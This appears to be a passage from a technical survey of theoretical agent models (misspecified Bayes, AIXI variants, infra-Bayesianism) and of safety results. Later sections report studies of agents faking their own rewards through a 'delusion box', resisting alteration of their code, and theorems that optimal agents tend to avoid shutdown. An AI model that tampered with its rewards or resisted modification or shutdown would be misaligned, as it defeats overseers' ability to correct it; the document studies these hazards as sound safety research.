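The agent's total loss never exceeds that of the hypothesis 0.4 by more than one bit, as the bound guarantees. But that hypothesis loses about 117 bits more than the true probability would in every 1,000 tosses, and so does the agent.

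Its actions are worse than its predictions. If it has to call each toss, it calls tails and is right 40% of the time. Had it believed the other hypothesis, which is further from the truth, it would have called heads and been right 60% of the time. Its beliefs are coherent, so nobody can make a Dutch book against it, but coherence does not protect an agent from exploitation if all its hypotheses are wrong. This agent will sell a ticket that pays $1 on heads for $0.40, and someone who buys one on every toss gains $0.20 a toss on average, with a risk that soon becomes small compared with the total gain.

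Oscillation occurs when two hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Suppose the coin is fair and the hypotheses are 0.3 and 0.7. If there have been $k$ more heads than tails, the odds in favour of 0.7 are $(7/3)^k$ to 1, or about 4,800 to 1 when $k$ is 10. After 10,000 tosses, $k$ is typically around 100 or −100, so the agent is almost certain of one of the hypotheses. But $k$ keeps returning to zero and changing sign, so the agent repeatedly switches from near-certainty in one hypothesis to near-certainty in the other.

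### Missing the best available hypothesis

Berk's conditions can fail even in ordinary statistics. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested Bayesian regression on simulated data. For each data point, they set all the explanatory variables and the outcome to exactly 0 with probability 1/2. Otherwise, they drew the variables at random and set the outcome to 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise. The Bayesian method averaged over linear models with up to 50 variables, and each model assumed the same amount of noise at every data point.

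That assumption was false, but the model with the first four variables could still express the correct formula, and it contained the hypothesis closest to the truth in relative entropy. The Bayesian method gave most of the probability to models with many more variables. Its predictions were poor, and it overestimated their accuracy. It recovered only with very large samples, and it needed more data when the researchers allowed 100 variables. They suspect it would never recover with infinitely many, but their experiments do not prove this. Peter Grünwald and John Langford had proved in 2007 that such a failure can happen in a more artificial problem.

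The method failed because a mixture of models can imitate data with two levels of noise, which none of the models can do alone. Where all the variables are 0, models with different coefficients make nearly the same prediction. Elsewhere they disagree, which spreads out the mixture's forecast. The mixture can therefore achieve a lower log loss than the best single model, but its estimates of the outcome are worse.

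Grünwald and van Ommen repair this by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(h \mid e) \propto P(e \mid h)^\eta\, P(h)$$

With $\eta = 1$ this is Bayes' theorem, and with $\eta = 0$ the agent learns nothing. SafeBayes tries several values of $\eta$, predicts each data point from the earlier ones, and keeps the value with the lowest total loss. This loss is the average loss of the individual hypotheses, weighted by current belief, rather than the loss of their mixture. A rate therefore can't score well just because the mixture imitates a distribution that no single hypothesis matches. Choosing $\eta$ by the usual Bayesian criterion gives a value close to 1 and does not help. In one experiment SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4. It needed about twice as much data as it did when the model was correct, as expected when half the points carry little information.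 With a correct model it did only slightly worse than standard Bayes.

The researchers say they chose their data to cause problems, and they leave open how often real data do the same. A lower learning rate also can't add a missing hypothesis. After 100 tosses in the coin example, a rate of 1/2 would give odds of about 100,000 to 1 instead of 10 billion to 1, still in favour of 0.4.

### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

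Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside the world, and its hypotheses predict only the percepts that follow. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant called joint AIXI, which uses a universal mixture to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if a single process had generated both. Joint AIXI's hypotheses leave out its own way of choosing actions, although predicting actions and percepts together seems natural for an agent that is part of its world. A similar problem arises when one AIXI has to predict another.

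Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to guarantee anything useful about the agent's actions, so they let an adversary choose them. In their simple test environment, the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives the same number as its reward. They proved that for some infinite sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture gives to the correct rewards falls towards 0.

Ordinary AIXI's mixture can't fail this way. One of its hypotheses is the copying environment, which predicts every reward with certainty, so the probability the mixture gives the correct rewards never falls below that hypothesis's prior weight. In joint AIXI's mixture, each hypothesis must also predict the actions, so the rule "the reward copies the action" is only part of a hypothesis. A hypothesis with the correct copying rule still loses weight when it predicts the actions badly. No program can generate the adversary's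 sequence, because that program combined with the copying rule would be a hypothesis that predicts both actions and rewards correctly.

A small change to the mixture removes this failure. Some programs never print another symbol, so the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1. If the agent divides these probabilities by their sum, its probability for the correct next percept approaches 1 in every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

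Neither theorem establishes what joint AIXI does when it chooses its own actions. It chooses them to maximize expected reward, so it may never produce the sequence on which it fails, though nobody has proved that it won't. The positive theorem guarantees accurate predictions only for the actions the agent takes. The agent can still be wrong about an action it never takes, and that error may be why it avoids the action.

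### Hypotheses that leave things out

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, lets an agent believe a hypothesis such as "the reward copies the action" without having to predict everything else. For each action, a hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over outcomes instead of a single distribution. The hypothesis is correct if the actual distribution is always in the set, even if that distribution changes from round to round in response to what the agent does.

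*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well. The people around it are much harder to predict, so a hypothesis can only narrow their behaviour down to a set of probability distributions.

The agent judges an action $a$ by the worst distribution in the set $h(a)$:

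$$v_h(a) = \min_{P \in h(a)} \mathbb{E}_P[\text{reward}]$$

The hypothesis "the probability of heads is between 0.5 and 0.7" is correct for the coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for each correct call, calling heads guarantees an average of at least 0.5, and calling tails guarantees at least 0.3. The agent therefore calls heads and averages 0.6.

At first the agent doesn't know which of its hypotheses is correct. Its regret after $T$ rounds is

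$$R_T = T \max_a v_{h^*}(a) - \mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}]$$

where $h^*$ is a correct hypothesis. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the agent's average reward ends up at least about as high as the best that $h^*$ guarantees. This is a weaker benchmark than the best action in hindsight, but in some of these problems competing with the best action in hindsight takes exponentially long. If several hypotheses are correct, the agent does about as well as the most favourable of their guarantees. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always correct, but it guarantees only the worst possible reward, so the agent still needs a hypothesis that is both correct and informative.

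Appel and Kosoy proved that regret over $T$ episodes can grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ in two broad families of problems. For one of these, learning in a world with a limited number of states, the best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. Over a million episodes, the two rates give 1,000 and 10,000, each multiplied by factors that depend on the problem. One of their methods runs a prediction market in which each hypothesis bets on the outcomes, an idea they trace partly to work by Garrabrant and colleagues. An additional, pessimistic bettor profits whenever the market's prediction of reward is too high.

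The agent also has to update on evidence differently. If it discarded the possibilities an observation ruled out, as a Bayesian does, it might abandon a good plan halfway through, because the worst case can differ before and after the observation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains the solution. For each distribution, the agent keeps a running total of the value it would have expected in the possibilities now ruled out, and includes that total when it looks for the worst case. If every set contains just one distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' theorem.

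Aryal and colleagues also built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind and measured how much reward it loses by being pessimistic. The agent chooses between two arms, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, but it doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the arm with the higher probability of reward also sometimes gives a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world and prepares for the worst, while the Bayesian agents start with a fixed probability.

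| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4.0% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 | 4.0% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 | 65.0% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0.0% |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent learned which arm gave the higher reward and then avoided it, because in a risky world that arm would be the trap. Its regret of 39.6 equals the loss from pulling the worse arm 99 times. In the mostly risky worlds, it did far better than a Bayesian with a very wrong prior, but no better than one with an accurate prior. The regret figures imply that each pull of the trapped arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe, or an average loss of 10. A Bayesian with an inaccurate prior that put the chance of a risky world at only 10% would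 therefore also have avoided the higher-reward arm once it knew which one that was. The infra-Bayesian agent handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems without changing states, and its creators acknowledge that its regret still grows in proportion to $T$.

Computation is the other difficulty, and Appel and Kosoy did not try to make their algorithms fast. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a special case in which a learner can achieve regret of roughly $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds in polynomial time, so its running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size and the number of rounds. In this case, actions are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome.

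The learner keeps a region of pairs of an action and an average outcome that it treats as possible. The region starts small, so the learner is at first optimistic about what the world can do to it. It repeats the action with the best worst case, with a penalty that makes outcomes far outside the region count for less. When the average outcome is too far outside the region, the learner enlarges the region and chooses again. The number of enlargements grows only as the logarithm of $T$. Apart from logarithmic factors, no learner can have regret that grows more slowly than this one's.

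Kosoy and Pathak also proved that small generalizations of the problem are NP-hard. One replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of possibilities. In these cases, finding the best action is hard even when the agent knows the correct hypothesis. They also constructed another problem in which finding the best action is easy but learning is still computationally hard, so a device that always found that action would not be enough to make learning easy in general.

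## Theorems about optimal policies, proved again for imperfect agents

Finding the best action can be so hard that a theorem about agents that always find it may not apply to any agent we could build. Researchers have extended two such theorems to imperfect agents. One is that most goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open, and the other is that a capable agent must have learned a model of its environment. In both cases, making the agent slightly worse weakens the conclusion at most slightly. However, an imperfect optimizer that rewrites itself can suffer losses that grow exponentially.

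### Why most rewards favour survival

Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that intelligent agents with very different goals would all try to survive and gain resources, because survival and resources help with almost any goal. Sceptics replied that this attributes human instincts to machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave a proof that does not rely on instincts. The proof covers optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, where the agent always sees which state it is in and its reward depends only on that state.

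A tiny version of the video game Pac-Man, one of their examples, illustrates the argument. The agent can go left, where a ghost kills it, or right, to a fork that leads to a cherry or an apple. Death, the cherry and the apple are end states, in which the agent stays forever. The agent maximizes its long-run average reward, so only the reward of the end state matters.

There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three end states. Death gets the 10 in two of them, so going left is optimal in two cases and going right in four.

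The general argument swaps rewards between states. If a reward function makes death the best end state, swapping the rewards of death and the cherry makes the cherry best, so the agent goes right. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so at least as many lead the agent right as lead it left. In the theorem, "most reward functions" means that, among all the ways of rearranging a reward function's values between states, those that lead the agent left never outnumber those that lead it right.

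The argument extends to larger environments if the options on the right include a copy of the options on the left, meaning that swapping states in pairs turns every long-run pattern of behaviour available on the left into one available on the right. If the agent discounts the future, the copy must also match the paths that lead to those patterns, which Turner and colleagues admit is hard to satisfy. They conclude that agents that maximize average reward tend to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is a single end state and an agent that stays on can usually reach many others.

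They also define how much power a state $s$ gives an agent with discount factor $\gamma$:

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest discounted reward the agent can expect from $s$ if its reward function is $R$, and the expectation averages over reward functions. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, death has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. The fork has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

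This definition assumes that the agent can find the best policy for every reward function. By that standard, anyone has the power to win the lottery, since some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that has $10^{10^{10}}$ possible actions. In one state, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. In a second state, one action leads to a third end state, another to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. With random rewards as before, the second state has more POWER (3/4, compared with 2/3 for the first). But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never discover the two rare actions, so the second state effectively offers it only one end state, worth 1/2 on average. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest measuring a limited agent's power by the policies it knows how to find.

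### Choosers that do not maximize

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the assumption that the agent picks the best outcome. The table gives the probability that different choosers pick death in the Pac-Man example. Each column covers two of the six reward assignments.

| Chooser | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
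| Maximizer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Boltzmann: probability proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$ | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| Satisficer: random choice among outcomes worth at least 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Minimizer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Random | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Stubborn: always death | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The maximizer, the Boltzmann chooser and even the minimizer favour survival in four of the six assignments and death in the other two. The satisficer favours survival in two and neither outcome in the other four. Only the stubborn chooser favours death more often than survival.

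All of these choosers except the stubborn one are retargetable. Let $p(X \mid \theta)$ be the probability that a procedure picks an outcome from the set $X$ when its parameter, here the reward assignment, is $\theta$. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is a rearrangement $\phi$ such that, for every $\theta$,

$$p(A \mid \theta) > p(B \mid \theta) \;\Rightarrow\; p(B \mid \phi\theta) > p(A \mid \phi\theta)$$

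If $n$ rearrangements each turn any parameter that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$, and always produce different parameters, then at least $n$ times as many rearrangements of any parameter favour $B$ as favour $A$. In the example, $A$ is death and $B$ is the two fruits. Death's reward can be swapped with either fruit's, so $n$ is 2. The stubborn chooser does not meet this condition because no swap changes its choice.

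Turner and Tadepalli prove that this ratio holds for any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes, if $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$. The result therefore applies to many imperfect agents, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. The random chooser "tends to seek power" only because it is alive in more of the possible outcomes than it is dead.

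The prediction also depends on which options the procedure chooses between. In Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game set in a temple full of traps, the player has five possible first moves. Suppose every move except climbing down is fatal. A chooser that picks the move with the highest immediate reward will favour a fatal move under at least four times as many rearrangements as it will favour climbing down. A chooser that picks among final outcomes will usually climb down, because survival leaves more outcomes available.

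### What the count leaves out

For a trained network, $\theta$ is the reward function used in training, and the procedure is the whole training process. Whether swapping two rewards would redirect the network's behaviour depends on how it learns, so retargetability has to be established for each training method. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to train an agent that leaves the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards in the other rooms therefore can't affect what the agent learns, and no swap can make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores far better, to be retargetable, but their argument is partly informal. They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since a method is more useful if it can teach many tasks.

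Even if a method is retargetable, the theorem counts all rearrangements of a reward function equally, whereas designers choose their reward functions deliberately. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in their original paper. They reply that designers may still find it hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking, but the theorem does not prove this.

Turner argued in 2022 that rewards adjust a network during training but do not necessarily become its goal. Turner and Tadepalli speculate in response that different rewards would still train different internal goals into an advanced agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, the training process could still be retargetable.

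Counting is a poor guide to what training produces. Most functions that correctly label a set of training photographs would mislabel new ones, yet trained networks often label new photographs correctly, because training strongly favours some functions over others. Applying the theorem to a trained system would therefore require evidence about which goals training favours.

The count also changes if rewards depend on more than the current state. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the original power-seeking paper, gave his twitching robot this kind of utility function. Suppose Pac-Man's reward depended on the full sequence of buttons pressed, including those pressed after death. Going left and going right would then lead to equally many sequences, so the swap argument would give no reason to expect one over the other.

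### Agents that adapt to change

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that copes well with enough changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not require an internal model, because the world is its own best model.

As an example of the method, suppose an agent scores 1 point for correctly guessing whether a lamp is on, and pressing a switch turns the lamp on with probability $p$. An observer who doesn't know $p$ wants to find it from the agent's guesses. The agent learns that someone will press the switch with probability $q$ and otherwise cut the power. The lamp will then be on with probability $qp$, so the agent should guess "on" once $qp$ exceeds 1/2. If its guess changes at $q = 0.625$, the observer can infer that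 $p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8$.

An agent whose expected score is only guaranteed to be within 0.05 of the best might change its guess a little early or late. The observer's estimate of $p$ would then fall between about 0.76 and 0.84.

Richens and Everitt showed that, for almost all environments, an optimal agent's decisions under every mixture of such changes determine the whole network of causes that influence its utility, including the probabilities. If the agent's expected utility falls short of the optimum by up to $\delta$, the recovered network may miss weak causal links, and for small $\delta$ the error in its probabilities grows in proportion to $\delta$. Conversely, an agent with a slightly wrong causal model can keep its shortfall in expected utility proportional to the model's error.

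The theorem requires the agent to handle changes to every variable in the environment. It also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis or a prediction, though Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this restriction.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions change their environment. The environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. It might be given the goal "clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger", which has a depth of 3 because it has three sub-goals. A goal may also offer alternatives.

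An agent with failure rate $\delta$ and maximum depth $n$ satisfies

$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \ge (1-\delta)\, \max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi)$$

for every goal $\psi$ of depth at most $n$, where $\pi$ ranges over all policies. This condition concerns only competence, so it also covers agents whose preferences violate the expected-utility axioms.

Suppose an observer wants to know $p$, the probability that a certain action in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways, both of which involve trying that action in $s$ a total of $N$ times:

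- Begin with move $a$, and then reach $s'$ on at most $k$ of the attempts.
- Begin with move $b$, and then reach $s'$ on more than $k$ of the attempts.

The agent's first move shows which way it has chosen. The second way is more likely to succeed when $k$ is low, and the first becomes more likely as $k$ rises. An optimal agent switches from the second to the first when $k$ reaches the median number of successes, which is close to $Np$. If $N$ is 100 and the agent switches at $k = 30$, then $p$ is about 0.30. Each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening move adds one, so this goal has a depth of 201.

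An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose an option that is only half as likely to succeed as the other, so it may switch too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the observer's estimate $\hat{p}$ still satisfies

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The table gives this limit for $p = 0.5$.

| Failure rate $\delta$ | Largest error at depth 201 | Largest error at depth 20,001 |
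|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.158 | 0.016 |
| 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.050 |

The error limit rises smoothly as the agent gets worse, but greater goal depth can offset the increase. Even an agent that succeeds only 1% as often as an optimal agent must have learned a fairly accurate model if it maintains that rate on goals of depth 20,001. For nearly optimal agents, the error is smaller than in the table and shrinks roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$. Errors do not accumulate as they can in a self-modifying agent, because the condition is as strict for long goals as for short ones.

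The result requires goals deeper than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next state, its policy gives no information about the numerical probabilities, because the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. A capable agent can also fail to learn about rare events. If an event's probability $p$ is 0.001, the error limit at depth 201 is about 0.003 even for a failure rate of 0. This is larger than $p$, so the agent need not have learned that the event is possible.

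Few real agents meet the condition, because always failing at a single achievable goal raises an agent's failure rate to 1, which makes the limit useless. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely on some goals at every depth tested. Good average performance was still enough in this small environment to recover models that were accurate on average, and the models' error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

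The proof also requires the agent to see the whole state of its environment, which an agent inside a much larger world cannot do. Richens and colleagues left open what an agent would have to learn about the parts it can't see. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), claims to extend the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

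The claim that an agent "contains" a world model is weaker than it sounds. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term "world model" covers many kinds of model, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues prove that someone with access to an agent's policy can work out the transition probabilities, but not that the agent uses them to plan. Perfect play can similarly be derived from the rules of chess, although extracting a model from a policy is much easier. At depth 201, it takes about 100 questions to extract each probability, and the test environment had 2,000 probabilities. The number of probabilities grows with the square of the number of states, so nobody could extract a complete model this way for an environment as large as the real world.

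## Safety theorems about AIXI and the assumptions they use

The theorems about power-seeking and world models now cover some imperfect agents, but most safety results about AIXI and its relatives assume agents with unlimited computation. Some describe a hazard, such as an agent that fakes its own rewards. Others guarantee that an agent of a particular design will avoid some kind of harm. Neither kind of result necessarily applies to a limited agent, which may be unable to cause the hazard or to meet the guarantee's conditions.

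The results draw on four premises. First, the agent's hypotheses form a universal class, or at least a very large one that contains the truth. Second, the agent computes an exact posterior, giving every hypothesis the weight that Bayes' theorem requires. Third, it plans exactly, so it always finds the best policy by its own standard. Fourth, it is separate from its environment, which Wyeth and Hutter take to mean that nothing in AIXI's world can overwrite its policy.

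All the results below rely on this separation, though one partly relaxes it. The table shows which other premises each argument uses.

| Result | Kind | Hypotheses needed | Exact posterior | Exact planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that can control its inputs fakes its rewards | Warning | Worlds that allow such control | Yes | Yes |
| Lowering all rewards can make an agent seek death | Warning | Only the true environment | No | Yes |
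| Survival makes AIXI confident that it is safe | Warning | A universal class | Yes | No |
| A bad prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy | Warning | A universal class | Yes | Yes |
| A pessimistic agent avoids causing unprecedented events | Guarantee | A large class that includes the truth | Yes | Yes |
| Staying close to a Bayesian imitator permits bad behaviour | Warning | A universal class | Yes | No |
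| Staying close to a pessimistic imitator keeps an agent close to the people it imitates | Guarantee | A class that includes the truth | Yes | No |

### Agents that control their own inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave AIXI-like agents a "delusion box", a program that changes observations before they reach the agent and that the agent can rewrite at every step. They compared four agents that differ only in what they value.

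The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can set the reward to the maximum of 1 forever. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to having such a box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if it has a box but doesn't use it. Faking the reward is worth more than $P$, and acting honestly is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box once

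$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

which is 2/3 if $\bar r$ is 0.5.

The goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose it could use the box to fake those observations in 3 steps but would need 10 steps to actually reach the goal. It will use the box if it assigns a probability above $2^{3-10}$, or 1/128, to the box's existence. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each correct prediction, so it has the box produce an easily predicted sequence.

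Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designers intended. It gets utility by ruling out hypotheses about the world, and observations it writes itself rule out very little, so Ring and Orseau conclude that it won't consistently use the box.

The goal-seeking agent fails because its utility depends only on what it observes, so its goal is to see certain observations. The argument does not cover an agent whose utility depends on the state of the world itself. The 2016 theorem on self-modification does not rule out an agent tampering with its own observations.

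Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. They assume that the agent has explored enough to be confident that the box exists. A limited agent can fall into the same behaviour without exact planning if it discovers that faking yields more reward than working.

They then put the agent's code inside the world, which can read and change it, although an infinitely fast device outside the world still runs it. In their simplest case, the code can only stay as it is or turn into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets its own reward to 0. An agent that fakes its rewards then gets the maximum exactly as long as its code survives. If it knows its environment, its best policy is the same as that of an agent that values only its own survival. An agent that fakes its rewards therefore has a reason to stop anyone from altering it, so it may not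 be harmless.

Orseau and Ring (2012) described an agent that is only a collection of bits in the world's memory. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. They favour reflective AIXI, but it also has unlimited computation, so they don't know how it would treat an opportunity to improve itself.

### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the probability missing from the universal mixture, some of whose programs stop producing output, as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. For an environment $\nu$, a history $h$ and an action $a$, this is

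$$L_\nu(h, a) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

The agent acts only in response to percepts, so if no percept arrives, it never acts again.

Martin and colleagues proved that such an agent behaves exactly as if death led to a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Outcomes missing from the sum and outcomes with a reward of 0 both add nothing to the expected reward, so the formula sets the value of death to 0 even though the designers never chose a value for it.

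Adding the same amount to every reward normally makes no difference to which policy is best. Here it can, because a dead agent does not receive the extra amount. Suppose staying alive gives a reward of 0.2 per step and the discount factor is 0.9. Staying alive then has a value of 2, while death has a value of 0. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, the value of staying alive falls to −8 and the agent prefers to die. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if no reward is negative and some alternative has a value above 0, and that it seeks certain death if all rewards are negative.

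They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent that became capable enough to destroy itself would then do so instead of making itself more intelligent. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous in its own way, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem.

The effect of shifting rewards does not depend on unlimited computation. A simple learning program has the same weakness if it stops collecting rewards when an episode ends. Designers can remove this weakness by giving death an explicit reward that shifts along with the other rewards.

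AIXI also becomes more confident that it is safe the longer it survives. Suppose an agent considers two worlds equally likely, and they are identical except that one has a 1% chance of killing it at each step and the other is safe. After it has survived 500 steps, the odds are about 150 to 1 in favour of the safe world. This reasoning is correct, because if half of a large group of such agents were in each world, more than 99% of the survivors would be in the safe one. But an agent that survives 500 steps in the dangerous world reaches the same conclusion, and the only possible evidence against this would be its own death.

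Martin and colleagues proved that this ratio never shifts towards the dangerous world. As AIXI survives, its estimate of the risk from the actions it takes falls towards 0, whatever the real risk is. The proof works for any sequence of actions, so it doesn't require AIXI to plan well. AIXI may still believe that other actions would kill it. For example, if it has always kept away from a cliff, it can't learn from its survival whether jumping would kill it.

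Martin and colleagues caution that computable agents may behave differently from the ones in their theorems, and this caution also applies to approximations of AIXI such as AIXItl and MC-AIXI.

### Priors that AIXI cannot unlearn

AIXI's prior depends on the choice of universal machine. This choice matters little for prediction, because changing the machine changes the number of errors on a computable sequence by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that it can matter greatly for action. For any computable policy $\pi$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some universal prior makes AIXI follow $\pi$ for as long as it expects $\pi$ to be worth more than $\varepsilon$, on a scale from 0 to 1.

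To construct this "dogmatic" prior, take an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent departs from $\pi$, $\nu$ sends it to "hell", where it gets a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts make the same predictions, so nothing it observes can change their relative weights. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the agent is always about 91% sure that departing from $\pi$ leads to hell. Departing is therefore worth at most about 0.09, even if everything goes perfectly in the other 9% of cases. Following $\pi$ is worth more than 0.1, so the agent keeps following it.

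The policy can be very poor. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. AIXI with this prior would be right a third of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time.

The claim that AIXI is the most intelligent possible agent depends on the choice of universal machine. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring intelligence by an agent's average reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same universal machine as the measure, but it can score close to the minimum if the machines differ. The measure's machine can also be chosen so that an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

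AIXI is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a second policy does better than the first in some environment, the two must act differently at some point, and another environment rewards the first policy's action there and punishes the second's. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

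Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes them. Suppose we accept a machine only if it and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program. A dogmatic machine can still pass if $\pi$ is simple. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it needs only 4 extra bits to simulate the standard machine. The program for the reverse simulation can also be short, because it consists mostly of descriptions of the standard machine, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$. The rule also doesn't specify which machine should be the standard.

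A dogmatic prior can also trap a limited agent, such as a Bayesian with just two hypotheses, one of them being that disobedience leads to hell. Leike and Hutter point out one exception. Bayesian planning eventually does as well as possible if the environment has finitely many states, the agent can always recover from its mistakes, and it looks further and further ahead as time passes.

Meulemans and colleagues recommend more exploration as a remedy, for example by Thompson sampling. Leike proved that Thompson sampling approaches the best achievable value in the long run. Exploring is risky, however. Tor Lattimore's exploring agent, BayesExp, performs well on average in the long run with any universal prior, but to do so it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

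### Pessimism and a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, proposed an agent that learns from a mentor instead of taking such risks itself. The mentor can be a person or a policy that the designers already know to be safe. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks its models of the world by posterior weight and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a share $\beta$ of its beliefs.
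2. It finds the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst of these models.
3. It draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how much that mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the worst-case value of its own policy by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is 0, it lets the mentor choose the action.

Let $E$ be an event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of disaster. Let $\mu_E$ be the hypothesis that the world behaves as it really does until $E$ happens, and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Cohen and Hutter's bound simplifies to

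$$P(\text{agent never causes the first } E) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior weight of $\mu_E$. The designers do not have to describe $E$ to the agent or even think of it in advance.

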